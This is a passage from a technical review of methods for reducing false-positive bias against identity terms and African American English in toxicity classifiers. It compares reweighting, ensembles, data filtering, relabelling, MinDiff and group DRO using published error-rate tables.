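| Wikipedia | None | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| Wikipedia | Balancing | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| Wikipedia | Weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| Jigsaw | None | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
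| Jigsaw | Balancing | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| Jigsaw | Weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

Weighting did about as well as the other methods and needed no new text. On the Wikipedia data, it cut the false positive equality difference by 35%, compared with 29% for balancing. The figures for the other two Wikipedia models are those of Dixon and colleagues divided by ten, which supports the idea that Dixon's published totals added up ten runs. If so, weighting reduced the typical distance between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate from about 14.5 percentage points to 9.4. Swapping equalised the error rates for men and women better than weighting did, but left the model less able to distinguish sexist templates from harmless ones.

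The Jigsaw result is the most impressive, because reweighting removed 97% of the false positive difference. The overall FPR on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, which left little room for differences between terms. The FNR also fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.1%, so the lower FPR did not come from letting more abuse through. Half of the template sentences are toxic, so these rates imply that accuracy on the templates rose from about 94.9% to 96.9%. The improvement in the false negative difference was not statistically significant.

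Zhang and colleagues measured performance on the original test data by AUC, which fell slightly on all three datasets, with the largest drop on the sexist tweets. Some loss is to be expected, since these test sets have the same skew as the training data. Zhang and colleagues did not report error rates by identity on real comments.

The weighting also failed to balance some words. In the Jigsaw data, "gay" originally appeared in 1.29% of toxic comments and 0.35% of all comments, and weighting brought these figures to 0.39% and 0.34%. For "american", the gap between the two figures rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues based the weights on the dataset's identity tags for each comment, which probably did not cover nationality.

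### When a group does attract more abuse

If comments about a group really are toxic more often, the weights can make a classifier miss more of that abuse. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues measured this kind of harm in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), using simulations motivated by medical screening. They used an older formula by Kamiran and Calders, which gives the same weights as Zhang's when Q(y) is the label's overall share.

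All the labels in the simulations were correct. In one set-up, a minority group made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of its members had a condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting raised the minority's false negative rate (FNR), the share of its cases that the model missed, from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the two groups' FNRs narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the rise in the minority's FNR. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. The minority's FNR rose with all six types of classifier tested, by between 3.9 and 6.2 points.

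Ionescu and colleagues also explain that in a correctly specified logistic regression that includes group membership, the weights multiply a group's odds by the overall odds divided by the group's own odds. For comments containing "gay", the factor is (0.096 / 0.904) / (0.574 / 0.426), or about 0.08. A comment that would have scored 90% then scores about 41%, below the usual 50% threshold. This correction is good if the word's high toxic share is an accident of sampling, but harmful if users of the site really do abuse gay people that often. A neural network may not lower every comment's score so evenly, and in Zhang's Jigsaw test the overall FNR on templates did not rise.

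### Weighting by phrases

Zhang's weights rely on identity terms or tags, so they do not address dialect. Mozafari and colleagues instead looked for any two-word phrase that occurred mostly in one class, using a method designed for fact-checking models. For each phrase j and class c, they computed the weighted share of the tweets containing the phrase that belong to the class:

b(j, c) = Σ (1 + αᵢ), over tweets with phrase j in class c / Σ (1 + αᵢ), over all tweets with phrase j

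They then chose a positive α for each tweet to make the largest share for each phrase as small as possible, with a penalty for large values of α. Suppose nine out of ten tweets containing a phrase are offensive. The method gives extra weight to the tenth, so the phrase predicts the label less well. The other nine lose no weight, but they count for relatively less. If all ten are offensive, no choice of weights changes the share.

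Mozafari and colleagues trained BERT on the Davidson dataset and on a merged version of the two Waseem datasets. They tested the models on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in white-aligned English from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus, because a test set from the same source as the training data would have had the same skew. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to its abusive labels.

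| Training data and label | AAE, before | AAE, after | White-aligned, before | White-aligned, after | Ratio, before | Ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem, racism | 4.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| Waseem, sexism | 16.2% | 23.5% | 5.5% | 9.2% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Davidson, hate | 5.8% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Davidson, offensive | 36.0% | 19.3% | 14.3% | 10.6% | 2.5 | 1.8 |

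All four ratios fell, but the results differed greatly between the two datasets. With the Davidson data, the average for "offensive" nearly halved on AAE tweets and also fell on white-aligned ones, and the gap shrank from 21.7 percentage points to 8.7. With the Waseem data, the average for "sexism" rose in both dialects, and the gap widened from 10.7 points to 14.3. Mozafari and colleagues write that the model became less likely to label AAE tweets sexist, but their table shows the opposite. For both Waseem labels together, the average for AAE tweets rose from 21.1% to 26.3%.

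The new tweets had not been labelled for toxicity, so these averages are not false positive rates. On test tweets from the original datasets, the F1 score fell from 81 to 78 for Waseem and from 91 to 86 for Davidson. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the drop to telltale phrases that appear in both the training and test tweets.

Mozafari and colleagues concluded that "substantial racial bias" remained after reweighting, and suggested that some of it came from BERT's earlier training on general text. The labels are another likely source. As they point out, annotators labelled many tweets as hateful or offensive without considering who was speaking, and reweighting does not change those labels.

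### Why wrong labels are harder to correct

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why skewed samples and wrong labels call for different corrections. If a text's chance of being sampled depends only on its group and label, a skewed sample multiplies the odds of a toxic label by the same factor for every text in a group. Weighting the texts also multiplies these odds, so the right weights cancel the skew exactly.

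Mislabelling does not multiply the odds of a toxic label by any such constant factor. If annotators mislabel 40% of a group's harmless posts as toxic, a type of post that is abusive half the time gets a toxic label 70% of the time, which multiplies its odds by 2.3. A type that is never abusive gets a toxic label 40% of the time, and no finite weight can bring those odds back to zero.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 AAE posts are abusive and 900 are harmless, and 10% of the whole dataset is labeled toxic. First, suppose that the labels are correct but the builders' keyword search left out 800 of the harmless AAE posts. Half of the remaining AAE posts are toxic, so toxic ones get a weight of 0.2 and harmless ones 1.8. The weighted toxic share of AAE posts is then 10%, the same as in the original 1,000.

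Now suppose that the dataset includes all 1,000 posts, but annotators misread an AAE expression in 400 of the harmless ones and label all 400 toxic. Half of the AAE posts again have a toxic label, so the weights are the same as before and the weighted toxic share is again 10%. The correction appears to have worked, even though the expression still appears only in posts labelled toxic and mislabelled posts now make up four-fifths of the toxic weight.

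Weighting does help if enough of the 400 posts have the right label:

| Share of the 400 posts mislabelled | Weight of a toxic label | Weight of a harmless label | Toxic share of the 400 posts after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.26 | 1.45 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.22 | 1.67 | 54% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 100% |

Without weights, a model with a threshold of 0.5 would tend to flag the expression once annotators mislabelled more than half of these posts, but with weights that share rises to about 88%. Reweighting can therefore counteract wrong labels, but only when correctly labelled posts of the same kind are available.

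Harmless AAE tweets may be very scarce. In the Davidson test set used by Xia and colleagues, annotators labelled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic. If the training tweets are similar, weighting them to match the whole Davidson dataset, which is 83% toxic, would give each harmless AAE tweet a weight of about 5.6 and still leave AAE tweets 83% toxic. A developer could aim for 10% toxic instead, but each harmless AAE tweet would then have a weight of 30, about 290 times that of a toxic one. The correction would depend on 3% of the AAE tweets, and any peculiarity in those few would strongly affect the model.

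### Tests with known labelling errors

Some studies have found that reweighting works well even when labels are wrong. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that biased annotators stay as close to the true labels as their bias allows. Under that assumption, they prove that training on the biased labels with suitable weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, although with a somewhat different mix of examples. Their method repeatedly retrains the model and adjusts the weights until the model meets a chosen fairness condition.

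Jiang and Nachum tested the weighting method on images of handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 88.18% without weights, 96.16% with them, and 97.85% for a model trained on the true labels, so weighting recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. The task was favourable because about 80% of the images of every other digit kept their correct label. Jiang and Nachum also knew that the true share of 2s was 10%, whereas nobody knows the true share of abuse in AAE.

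In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) used data on income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. They changed up to 90% of a disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones and tested the models on unaltered data. Kamiran and Calders' weights were among the few corrections that kept the models' error rate and unfairness fairly stable as more labels were changed.

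Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out in theory when reweighting succeeds. They assumed two groups have the same true base rate, and that annotators wrongly give some members of one group the unfavourable label at random. Given enough data, reweighting then finds the best classifier. It also succeeds when the sample is skewed but the labels are correct. It can fail when the sample is skewed and some labels are wrong, because one fault can hide the other. For example, if a dataset leaves out many abusive AAE posts and annotators label harmless ones toxic, the toxic share of AAE posts may be close to that of other posts. Every weight is then close to 1, and the wrong labels keep their full effect.

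Blum and Stangl proved that a different method can handle both faults. It requires the model to give the favourable result to the same share of deserving people in each group, which for a toxicity filter means equal false positive rates. The proof assumes that the unaffected group is large enough and the labels are not too noisy.

In both experiments, and in Blum and Stangl's proofs, the labeling errors are random within a group or across the dataset. Errors in labeling AAE are more likely to cluster around particular words, such as reclaimed slurs and the suffix "-ass", where there may be few correct labels to offset the wrong ones. Neither experiment used toxicity data, so it is still unclear how well reweighting handles this kind of error.

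A test on toxicity data would also need trustworthy labels for scoring. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) shows why, using records of 856 students whose exam results are known. Other researchers had primed annotators to make predictions biased against male students. The standard methods used for comparison in the study seemed to perform better when scored against those biased predictions than against the real results. Toxicity datasets have no equivalent of exam results to check their labels against.

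## 2021: methods compared on the same data, and relabelling

The studies up to 2020 used different datasets and different definitions of AAE, so their results can't show which method works best. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several methods on one dataset, the Founta tweets. They merged the "hateful" and "abusive" labels into "toxic" and left out spam, leaving 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. They chose methods that had worked well on other language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, and skipped adversarial training because Xia's team had found only small improvements with it.

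To see where errors occurred, they sorted suspect words into three categories: harmless identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim"; slurs and other identity terms that can be offensive, including reclaimed ones such as "queer"; and swear words.

### Discounting known cues

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, developed a method for cues that researchers already know to be misleading. A simple model learns to predict the label from the cue alone, for example from the number of swear words in a tweet. The main classifier then trains in an ensemble with it:

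combined prediction = softmax(log p + g × log b)

Here p is the main classifier's probabilities for the two labels, and b is the simple model's. The weight g is never negative, and the main classifier learns how large to make it for each text. Softmax rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The training loss depends only on the combined prediction. After training, the developers discard the simple model and use the main classifier alone.

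Suppose the simple model gives any tweet with a swear word a 90% probability of being toxic, and g is 1. If the main classifier gives 50%, the combined prediction is already 90%, so training on a toxic tweet does little to make the main classifier rely on the swear word. If the tweet is harmless, the main classifier has to give a 90% probability of harmless to bring the combined prediction down to 50%. Training therefore pushes the main classifier to use other evidence.

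With g fixed at 1, the method assumes that the cue is independent of the rest of the text once the label is known. When Clark and colleagues broke that assumption in artificial data, the main classifier learned to predict and cancel out the simple model's mistakes, which left it biased in the opposite direction. With a learned g, the main classifier can switch off the simple model for texts where the assumption fails. But it could also switch off the simple model for every text and learn the cue itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage that.

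Zhou and colleagues built one ensemble around swear words, one around all three word categories and one around the probabilities from the dialect estimator. They could not build a useful one around harmless identity terms alone. Those terms appear in only about 4% of the training tweets, and a model given nothing else was just 63% accurate.

### Dropping predictable examples

The other two methods need no list of cues. They filter the training data on the theory that very predictable examples often contain a misleading shortcut.

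Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a filter called AFLite. It starts with a numerical representation of each text, taken from a model trained on a small part of the data. It then randomly splits the texts in two many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and testing it on the other. A text's predictability is the share of its tests in which the classifier got its label right. AFLite removes the most predictable texts and repeats these steps until the dataset reaches a target size or no highly predictable texts remain.

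AFLite kept 182,000 of the 550,000 examples in a dataset of sentence pairs. A model trained on the examples it kept answered 46% of one kind of trick question correctly, compared with 28% for a model trained on the full dataset and 20% for one trained on 182,000 randomly chosen examples.

The second filter, DataMaps, comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. They trained a classifier for E epochs and recorded the probability that it gave to each example's assigned label y after every epoch:

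confidence = (1/E) Σ pₑ(y | x)

An example's variability is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability. Many hard examples had wrong labels. In one dataset, Swayamdipta and colleagues used low confidence to flag examples, and 67% of those they checked were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the rest.

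Labelling errors about dialect may be easier to predict than random ones. If annotators usually mislabel an AAE expression as toxic, a classifier will learn that label with confidence, so keeping only hard examples could remove many of these errors. In the Founta data, which fit this explanation, the correlation between AAE and toxic labels was 0.41 in the full set, 0.29 in the hard subset and 0.53 in the easy one.

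Each filter cut the training data to a third of its original size and kept the same proportion of toxic tweets. Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier on a random third of the data, to separate the effect of how the examples were chosen from the effect of having fewer of them.

### Errors that moved between kinds of words

The table shows overall accuracy and the FPR on tweets containing each kind of word, averaged over three runs. All the classifiers were versions of RoBERTa.

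| Method | Accuracy | FPR, harmless identity terms | FPR, slurs and similar terms | FPR, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.21% | 10.24% | 85.71% | 64.72% |
| Ensemble, swear words | 89.65% | 13.99% | 85.71% | 43.74% |
| Ensemble, all three categories | 90.44% | 11.15% | 71.43% | 44.55% |
| Random third | 94.07% | 9.33% | 83.33% | 67.15% |
| AFLite | 93.86% | 11.26% | 85.71% | 67.97% |
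| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.33% | 7.39% | 85.71% | 64.39% |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.50% | 6.26% | 85.71% | 61.95% |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.00% | 5.92% | 83.33% | 60.33% |

The ensemble aimed at swear words cut the false positive rate (FPR) on tweets containing them by about a third, but the FPR on tweets containing harmless identity terms rose from 10.24% to 13.99%. A classifier trained to rely less on swear words may rely more on other words that often appear in toxic tweets, including the names of groups.

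By a rough calculation from the published accuracy and F1 scores, the ensemble also caught about 530 fewer toxic tweets in a test set of 12,893, and it flagged no fewer harmless tweets overall. Adding the simple model back restored the accuracy to about 94%, so a failed training run does not explain the loss. Swear words do help to identify abuse in this dataset, at least as its annotators defined it.

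The ensembles' one clear advantage was on a test of 3,000 handwritten sentences whose toxic examples contain almost no swearing, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". They recognised toxicity there better than the uncorrected classifier, and the filters did not, but every model did badly.

Training on hard examples lowered the FPR on identity terms by about four points with no loss of accuracy. Training on easy ones lowered it slightly more, even though identity terms predict toxicity better in that subset than in the full data. But the F1 score of the model trained on easy examples fell from 89.8 to 86.8 on tweets with identity terms, so it may simply have flagged fewer of those tweets. The strength of word associations in the training set therefore doesn't determine how biased the classifier will be.

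The figures for slurs are very weak evidence. They are consistent with a test set containing only 14 harmless tweets of this kind. If so, the difference between 85.71% and 83.33% is one tweet in one of the three runs.

With another method, errors moved from identity terms to dialect. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used the same data and word categories with a smaller version of RoBERTa. One component selects which words of a tweet the classifier receives. A second classifier receives the same words plus either the category of suspect word in the tweet or the tweet's dialect. Training penalises the selector if this extra information improves the second classifier's predictions, so the selector learns to keep words whose connection with toxicity is the same in every category or dialect.

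| Method | F1, all tweets | FPR, harmless identity terms | FPR, swear words | FPR, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 8.4% | 63.4% | 16.9% |
| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3% | 61.7% | 18.7% |
| Selection by word category | 91.0 | 3.4% | 61.1% | 19.6% |
| Selection by dialect | 91.0 | 3.4% | 57.9% | 14.0% |

Deleting the listed words more than doubled the FPR on tweets that had contained identity terms. Chuang and colleagues suspect that words missing from the list carried the same associations. Selection by word category worked well for identity terms but raised the FPR on AAE, while selection by dialect lowered all three rates.

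That last result is the best in the table, but the comparison favours it. For each corrected model, Chuang and colleagues took the saved versions whose F1 scores were close enough to the best and picked the one with the lowest FPR on validation data. The F1 score on AAE tweets also dropped from 95.9 to 93.1, and they did not test the model on tweets from another source.

### From dialect to the race of the author

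Zhou and colleagues did run such a test. On the Founta test set, the dialect ensemble lowered the FPR on AAE tweets only slightly, from 16.84% to 16.07%. Training on hard examples lowered it to 13.71%, the lowest rate of any filter, and training on easy examples raised it to 19.46%.

They then ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by participants in Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey, who had reported their own race. The tweets have no toxicity labels, so the table shows the share that each classifier flagged. The comparison assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often.

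| Training data or method | AAE FPR, Founta | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.84% | 12.61% | 7.24% | 1.74 |
| Dialect ensemble | 16.07% | 12.55% | 7.50% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 16.67% | 13.24% | 8.28% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.84% | 11.64% | 7.32% | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 15.99% | 12.17% | 6.75% | 1.80 |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.71% | 11.67% | 6.36% | 1.84 |
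| DataMaps, easy | 19.46% | 16.30% | 8.46% | 1.94 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.69% | 10.60% | 6.93% | 1.53 |

The filter that did best on AAE worsened the ratio between the shares of African American and white authors' tweets that the classifier flagged, from 1.74 to 1.84. The share fell by 0.94 percentage points for African American authors and by 0.88 points for white authors, so the gap in points hardly changed. The ratio rose because the share for white authors started much lower and therefore fell by a larger proportion.

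Training on a random third of the data, with no debiasing, lowered the ratio to 1.60. The resulting classifier flagged more tweets from both groups, with the larger increase for white authors. AFLite reached almost the same ratio in a better way, by flagging fewer tweets from African American authors while the rate for white authors stayed about the same. Yet AFLite had not reduced the FPR on AAE in the Founta test set. For these methods, results on the original dataset were a poor guide to results on new tweets.

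The differences are small, though, and Zhou and colleagues published no margins of error for them. If the 12,000 tweets reflect the survey's mix of participants, about 1,100 came from African American authors, and the improvement of 0.94 points is about 10 tweets. The survey covered only people willing to share their Twitter accounts, so neither group is a representative sample.

### Relabelling with machine-written paraphrases

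For the last row of the table, Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the training labels instead of trying to keep the classifier from learning their bias. Priming had led annotators to judge AAE tweets as less offensive, and the team wanted a similar correction without new annotators. They assumed that a tweet in AAE should have the same label as the same message in white-aligned English.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce the second version. Each prompt contained four example pairs from the work of the linguist Arthur Spears, such as "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday", followed by a tweet to convert. The converted tweets were then run through the uncorrected classifier and another of the same design trained on converted tweets. If either classified the new version of a toxic-labelled AAE tweet as harmless, the researchers changed the original tweet's label to harmless.

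Relabelling changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets in the training data, or 12%. For example, "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" and lost its toxic label. A classifier trained on the corrected data had an FPR of 12.69% on AAE tweets, the lowest of any method in the comparison. Its F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but this drop is hard to interpret because the uncorrected test labels probably contain the same errors.

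Relabelling also gave the best result on data from another source, where the classifier flagged African American authors' tweets at 1.53 times the rate of white authors' tweets. The disparity shrank because the share flagged fell by two percentage points for African American authors and by 0.3 points for white authors. Only AFLite had a similar pattern, with about half the reduction.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the relabelled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes would be wrong, although with a sample of 50 the agreement rate could be off by roughly ten percentage points either way. The researchers knew the tweets had been relabelled, and they didn't check the 88% of toxic labels that the procedure left unchanged.

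A paraphrase can also remove the abuse along with the dialect. GPT-3 replaced a reclaimed slur with "guy" in one tweet, which seems right in that case, but the same softening could turn a real insult into an acceptable remark. The published results don't include a false negative rate for AAE tweets, so they don't show how much abuse the retrained classifier missed.

Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and "strongly caution" against using it in real applications. GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE in training, and language models sometimes produce toxic text, which could make a converted tweet look worse than the original. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* later supported the concern about GPT-3's command of the dialect. It tested six language models on tasks that included rewriting texts between African American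 and white mainstream English, and found dialect bias in their performance. Zhou and colleagues recommend using human-written paraphrases and annotators who speak AAE or have studied it.

### A specialist model for AAE

In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues proposed classifying flagged AAE tweets a second time. A general BERT classifier first classifies every tweet. If it flags one, the dialect estimator checks whether the tweet is probably in AAE, and if so, a specialist classifier determines the final label.

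The specialist is a BERT model trained first to fill in missing words in unlabelled tweets from Blodgett's AAE corpus, then to classify toxicity using the labelled AAE tweets. The first stage is meant to help the model classify the dialect more fairly, much as priming helped annotators. But the toxicity labels used in the second stage still come from unprimed annotators.

The specialist can only cancel flags, so the full system can never flag more AAE tweets, harmless or abusive, than the general classifier inside it. Tweets in other dialects keep the general classifier's result.

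Halevy and colleagues compared the system with the penalty on word importance that Kennedy's team had developed, here applied to identity terms and AAE pronoun forms, and with a method called MinDiff. These are averages over ten runs on the Founta data:

| Method | F1 | FPR, AAE | FNR, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 0.896 | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| Penalty on word importance | 0.895 | 20.6% | 0.6% |
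| MinDiff | 0.429 | 8.2% | 52.6% |
| Specialist for AAE | 0.896 | 18.3% | 1.6% |

The specialist cut the false positive rate on AAE tweets by a fifth, from 22.9% to 18.3%, without lowering overall F1. That is a difference of less than one tweet per run, because the test set held only 117 AAE tweets, of which annotators had labelled 14.5%, or about 17, harmless. Over the same runs, the system missed about 1.5 more of the roughly 100 AAE tweets labelled toxic. It still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as others.

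Other results in the study suggest that changes of this size could be noise. On a merged dataset from four sources, the specialist lowered the FPR on AAE from 30.0% to 27.7%. The FPR on other tweets rose from 4.6% to 5.2%, although the specialist does not classify tweets that the estimator assigns to other dialects. The general classifier inside the system probably differed slightly from the one used for comparison, and that difference could have affected the AAE results too.

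### How MinDiff collapsed

MinDiff had the lowest FPR on AAE in the table, and it was also the least useful classifier. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, designed it at Google to equalise false positive rates directly. It adds to the usual loss L a penalty for any difference between two groups' scores on harmless examples:

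Loss = L + λ × MMD(scores of harmless posts in group A, scores of harmless posts in group B)

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of scores are. It uses a function k that is large when two scores are close together:

MMD = average k within A − 2 × average k between A and B + average k within B

If the two sets have the same distribution, scores are as close between groups as within them, and the penalty is near zero. Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't require keeping a second model in balance with the first. The penalty also excludes the scores of abusive posts, so groups with different rates of abuse can still have different flag rates.

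The method worked well where data were plentiful. In predicting income from census records of over 40,000 people, it reduced the gap in FPRs between men and women from 0.12 to under 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 84.5% to a little over 83%. In a large production classifier, Prost and colleagues found that the protected group's FPR was 2.8 times the majority's with this method, compared with 5.2 times with an older penalty based on correlation.

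But a model that gives every text the same score also has a penalty of zero, and this seems to be roughly what happened in Halevy's experiments. On the Founta data, the F1 score averaged 0.429 with a standard deviation of 0.453, which fits a mixture of nearly normal runs and runs that flagged almost nothing. The second kind would make the average FPR misleadingly low. On the Davidson data, where most tweets are labelled toxic, MinDiff instead flagged too many tweets. It missed very few toxic ones, but its FPR was 74.6% on AAE tweets and 60.1% on others, compared with 30.8% and 10.8% for uncorrected BERT.

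The shortage of harmless AAE tweets is a likely cause. Halevy and colleagues note that the data available for each group limit the method, and they count only about 200 AAE tweets labelled harmless in the whole Founta dataset and about 100 in the Davidson dataset. A penalty estimated from so few scores is unstable, and if it is also strong, it can pull a model towards the trivial solution.

Developers kept using MinDiff elsewhere. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023) applied it to a real classifier for enforcing content policies, and *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) still used it as a comparison method. MinDiff's failure on AAE tweets is therefore better evidence about the data than about the method in general.

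### When a missed tweet is a wrong label

Halevy and colleagues see the specialist model's higher false negative rate on African American English as a possible sign of success. If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, a method that corrects for it should appear to miss more abuse.

They checked this by reading all 17 AAE tweets that their system got wrong in one run. Ten were labelled toxic, but the system had passed them. The researchers judged five of these ten labels wrong, including the one on "yall trash but cold", and found two more unclear. The other three of the ten tweets were abusive, but the estimator had misclassified them as AAE and sent them to the specialist, which cancelled the flag. In one of the three, the user told a Haitian target to commit suicide.

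One of the seven apparent false positives was a real attack that annotators had labelled harmless. In total, the researchers attributed six of the 17 errors to incorrect labels. They concluded that standard measures understate how well such methods work.

The argument is sound, but a higher FNR alone does not prove it, because a classifier that had become worse at detecting abuse in AAE would show the same rise. Distinguishing the two requires rereading the tweets, which the system's designers did themselves. They judged half of the apparent misses to be label errors and nearly a third to be abuse that the uncorrected classifier would have caught.

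### Too few harmless tweets to test on

As in the adversarial studies, the results depend heavily on how researchers define AAE. Zhou and colleagues assigned each tweet to its most probable dialect, which gave them thousands of AAE tweets. Halevy and colleagues required an estimated AAE probability of at least 60% and found 1,265 such tweets in the whole Founta dataset. When they repeated their analysis with an 80% cut-off, seven AAE tweets remained in the test set. The published rates imply that only one of those was harmless, so the FPR in any single run could only be 0% or 100%.

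On the Davidson data, Zhou and colleagues tried the ensemble for all three word categories. They reported that the false positive rate rose from 25.00% to 28.57% for harmless identity terms and from 63.64% to 72.73% for swear words, but fell from 57.14% to 42.86% for slurs and similar terms. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 28, 11 and 7 harmless tweets, so each change probably reflects a single tweet. The dialect ensemble lowered the rate on AAE tweets from 24.76% to 22.86%, which is consistent with a change of two tweets out of 105.

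Both teams repeated the training with different random seeds on the Founta data. This shows how much the result varies between training runs, but it does not solve the problem, because every run is tested on the same few tweets. To distinguish an FPR of 22.9% from one of 18.3% at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,200 harmless AAE tweets for each classifier, or somewhat fewer if both were tested on the same tweets. The entire Founta dataset contains only about a sixth of that number at Halevy's 60% cut-off.

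## 2021 to 2024: tests on new data, new terms and smaller groups

A larger test set would give more precise error rates. But if its posts came from the same source as the training data, it would still not show how a classifier behaves elsewhere. Researchers call a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. Three kinds matter here:

- A new mix of groups: the posts come from the same source, but groups that were rare in training count for more in the test.
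- A new site or period: people write about different things, in different words, and annotators may apply a different definition of abuse.
- Missing terms: the posts name groups, or use words, that the developers left off their list.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Masking, for example, treated the listed terms identically on a new forum in 2018 but had almost no effect on the held-out terms.

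### A new mix of groups

The standard test for the first kind of shift is CivilComments-WILDS, one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for studying distribution shift. It contains the roughly 450,000 comments that Borkan's team had labelled for toxicity and identity. A majority of at least ten crowdworkers decided each toxicity label. The benchmark uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white.

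Koh and colleagues put 269,038 comments in the training set, 45,180 in a validation set for choosing between models, and 133,782 in the test set. They kept all comments on the same article together, so a model can't gain by having seen part of a test discussion. But every comment comes from the same commenting platform, Civil Comments, and most are from a single year. The shift lies in the scoring, which gives a small group as much influence as a large one:

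worst-group accuracy = the smallest value of 1 − FPRₐ or 1 − FNRₐ, over all identities a

The score is the lowest of 16 accuracies, which are measured separately on the toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities. A score of 60% means that the classifier flags 40% of the harmless comments or misses 40% of the toxic ones for at least one identity, and that neither error rate is higher for any identity. Koh and colleagues separated the two errors because a model could have the same overall accuracy on two identities while flagging too many harmless comments about one and missing too many toxic comments about the other.

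Group-robust training aims at this score directly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all comments, so a small group has little influence. The best-known robust method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

minimise the largest value, over groups g, of (1/n_g) Σ L(f(x), y)

The sum runs over the n_g comments in group g. Group DRO gives each group a weight that rises during training when the group's loss is high compared with the others, whereas ordinary reweighting fixes the weights in advance.

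Koh and colleagues compared the methods using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting | Toxic, harmless | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Toxic, harmless | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Reweighting | The same, split by mention of Black identity | 89.2% | 66.2% |
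| Group DRO | The same, split by mention of Black identity | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Two other methods, which penalise differences between groups, scored 65.6% and 66.3%.

The rise from 56% to about 69% is weak evidence about false positives, because the ordinary model's weak point was missed abuse. For example, it caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. The corrections gave toxic comments more weight, which makes a model flag more comments. Average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%, and about 89% of comments are harmless, so unless the reweighted model missed more abuse, its overall FPR rose by at least 2.7 percentage points.

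Koh and colleagues' error rates by identity for the group DRO model with two groups show that false positives remained uneven. The table lists these rates and the share of test comments that annotators labelled toxic, which is calculated from the group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Labelled toxic | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
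| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The model flagged harmless comments mentioning Black people nearly four times as often as those mentioning Christians. The FPR followed the toxic share almost exactly, as it would if the classifier had learned to treat the identity as evidence of toxicity. But flags were no less reliable for the groups with high FPRs. By calculation, 57% of the flagged comments mentioning Black people carried a toxic label, compared with 49% of those mentioning Christians. Equalising the FPRs would probably widen this gap, which is the conflict that Chouldechova's equation describes.

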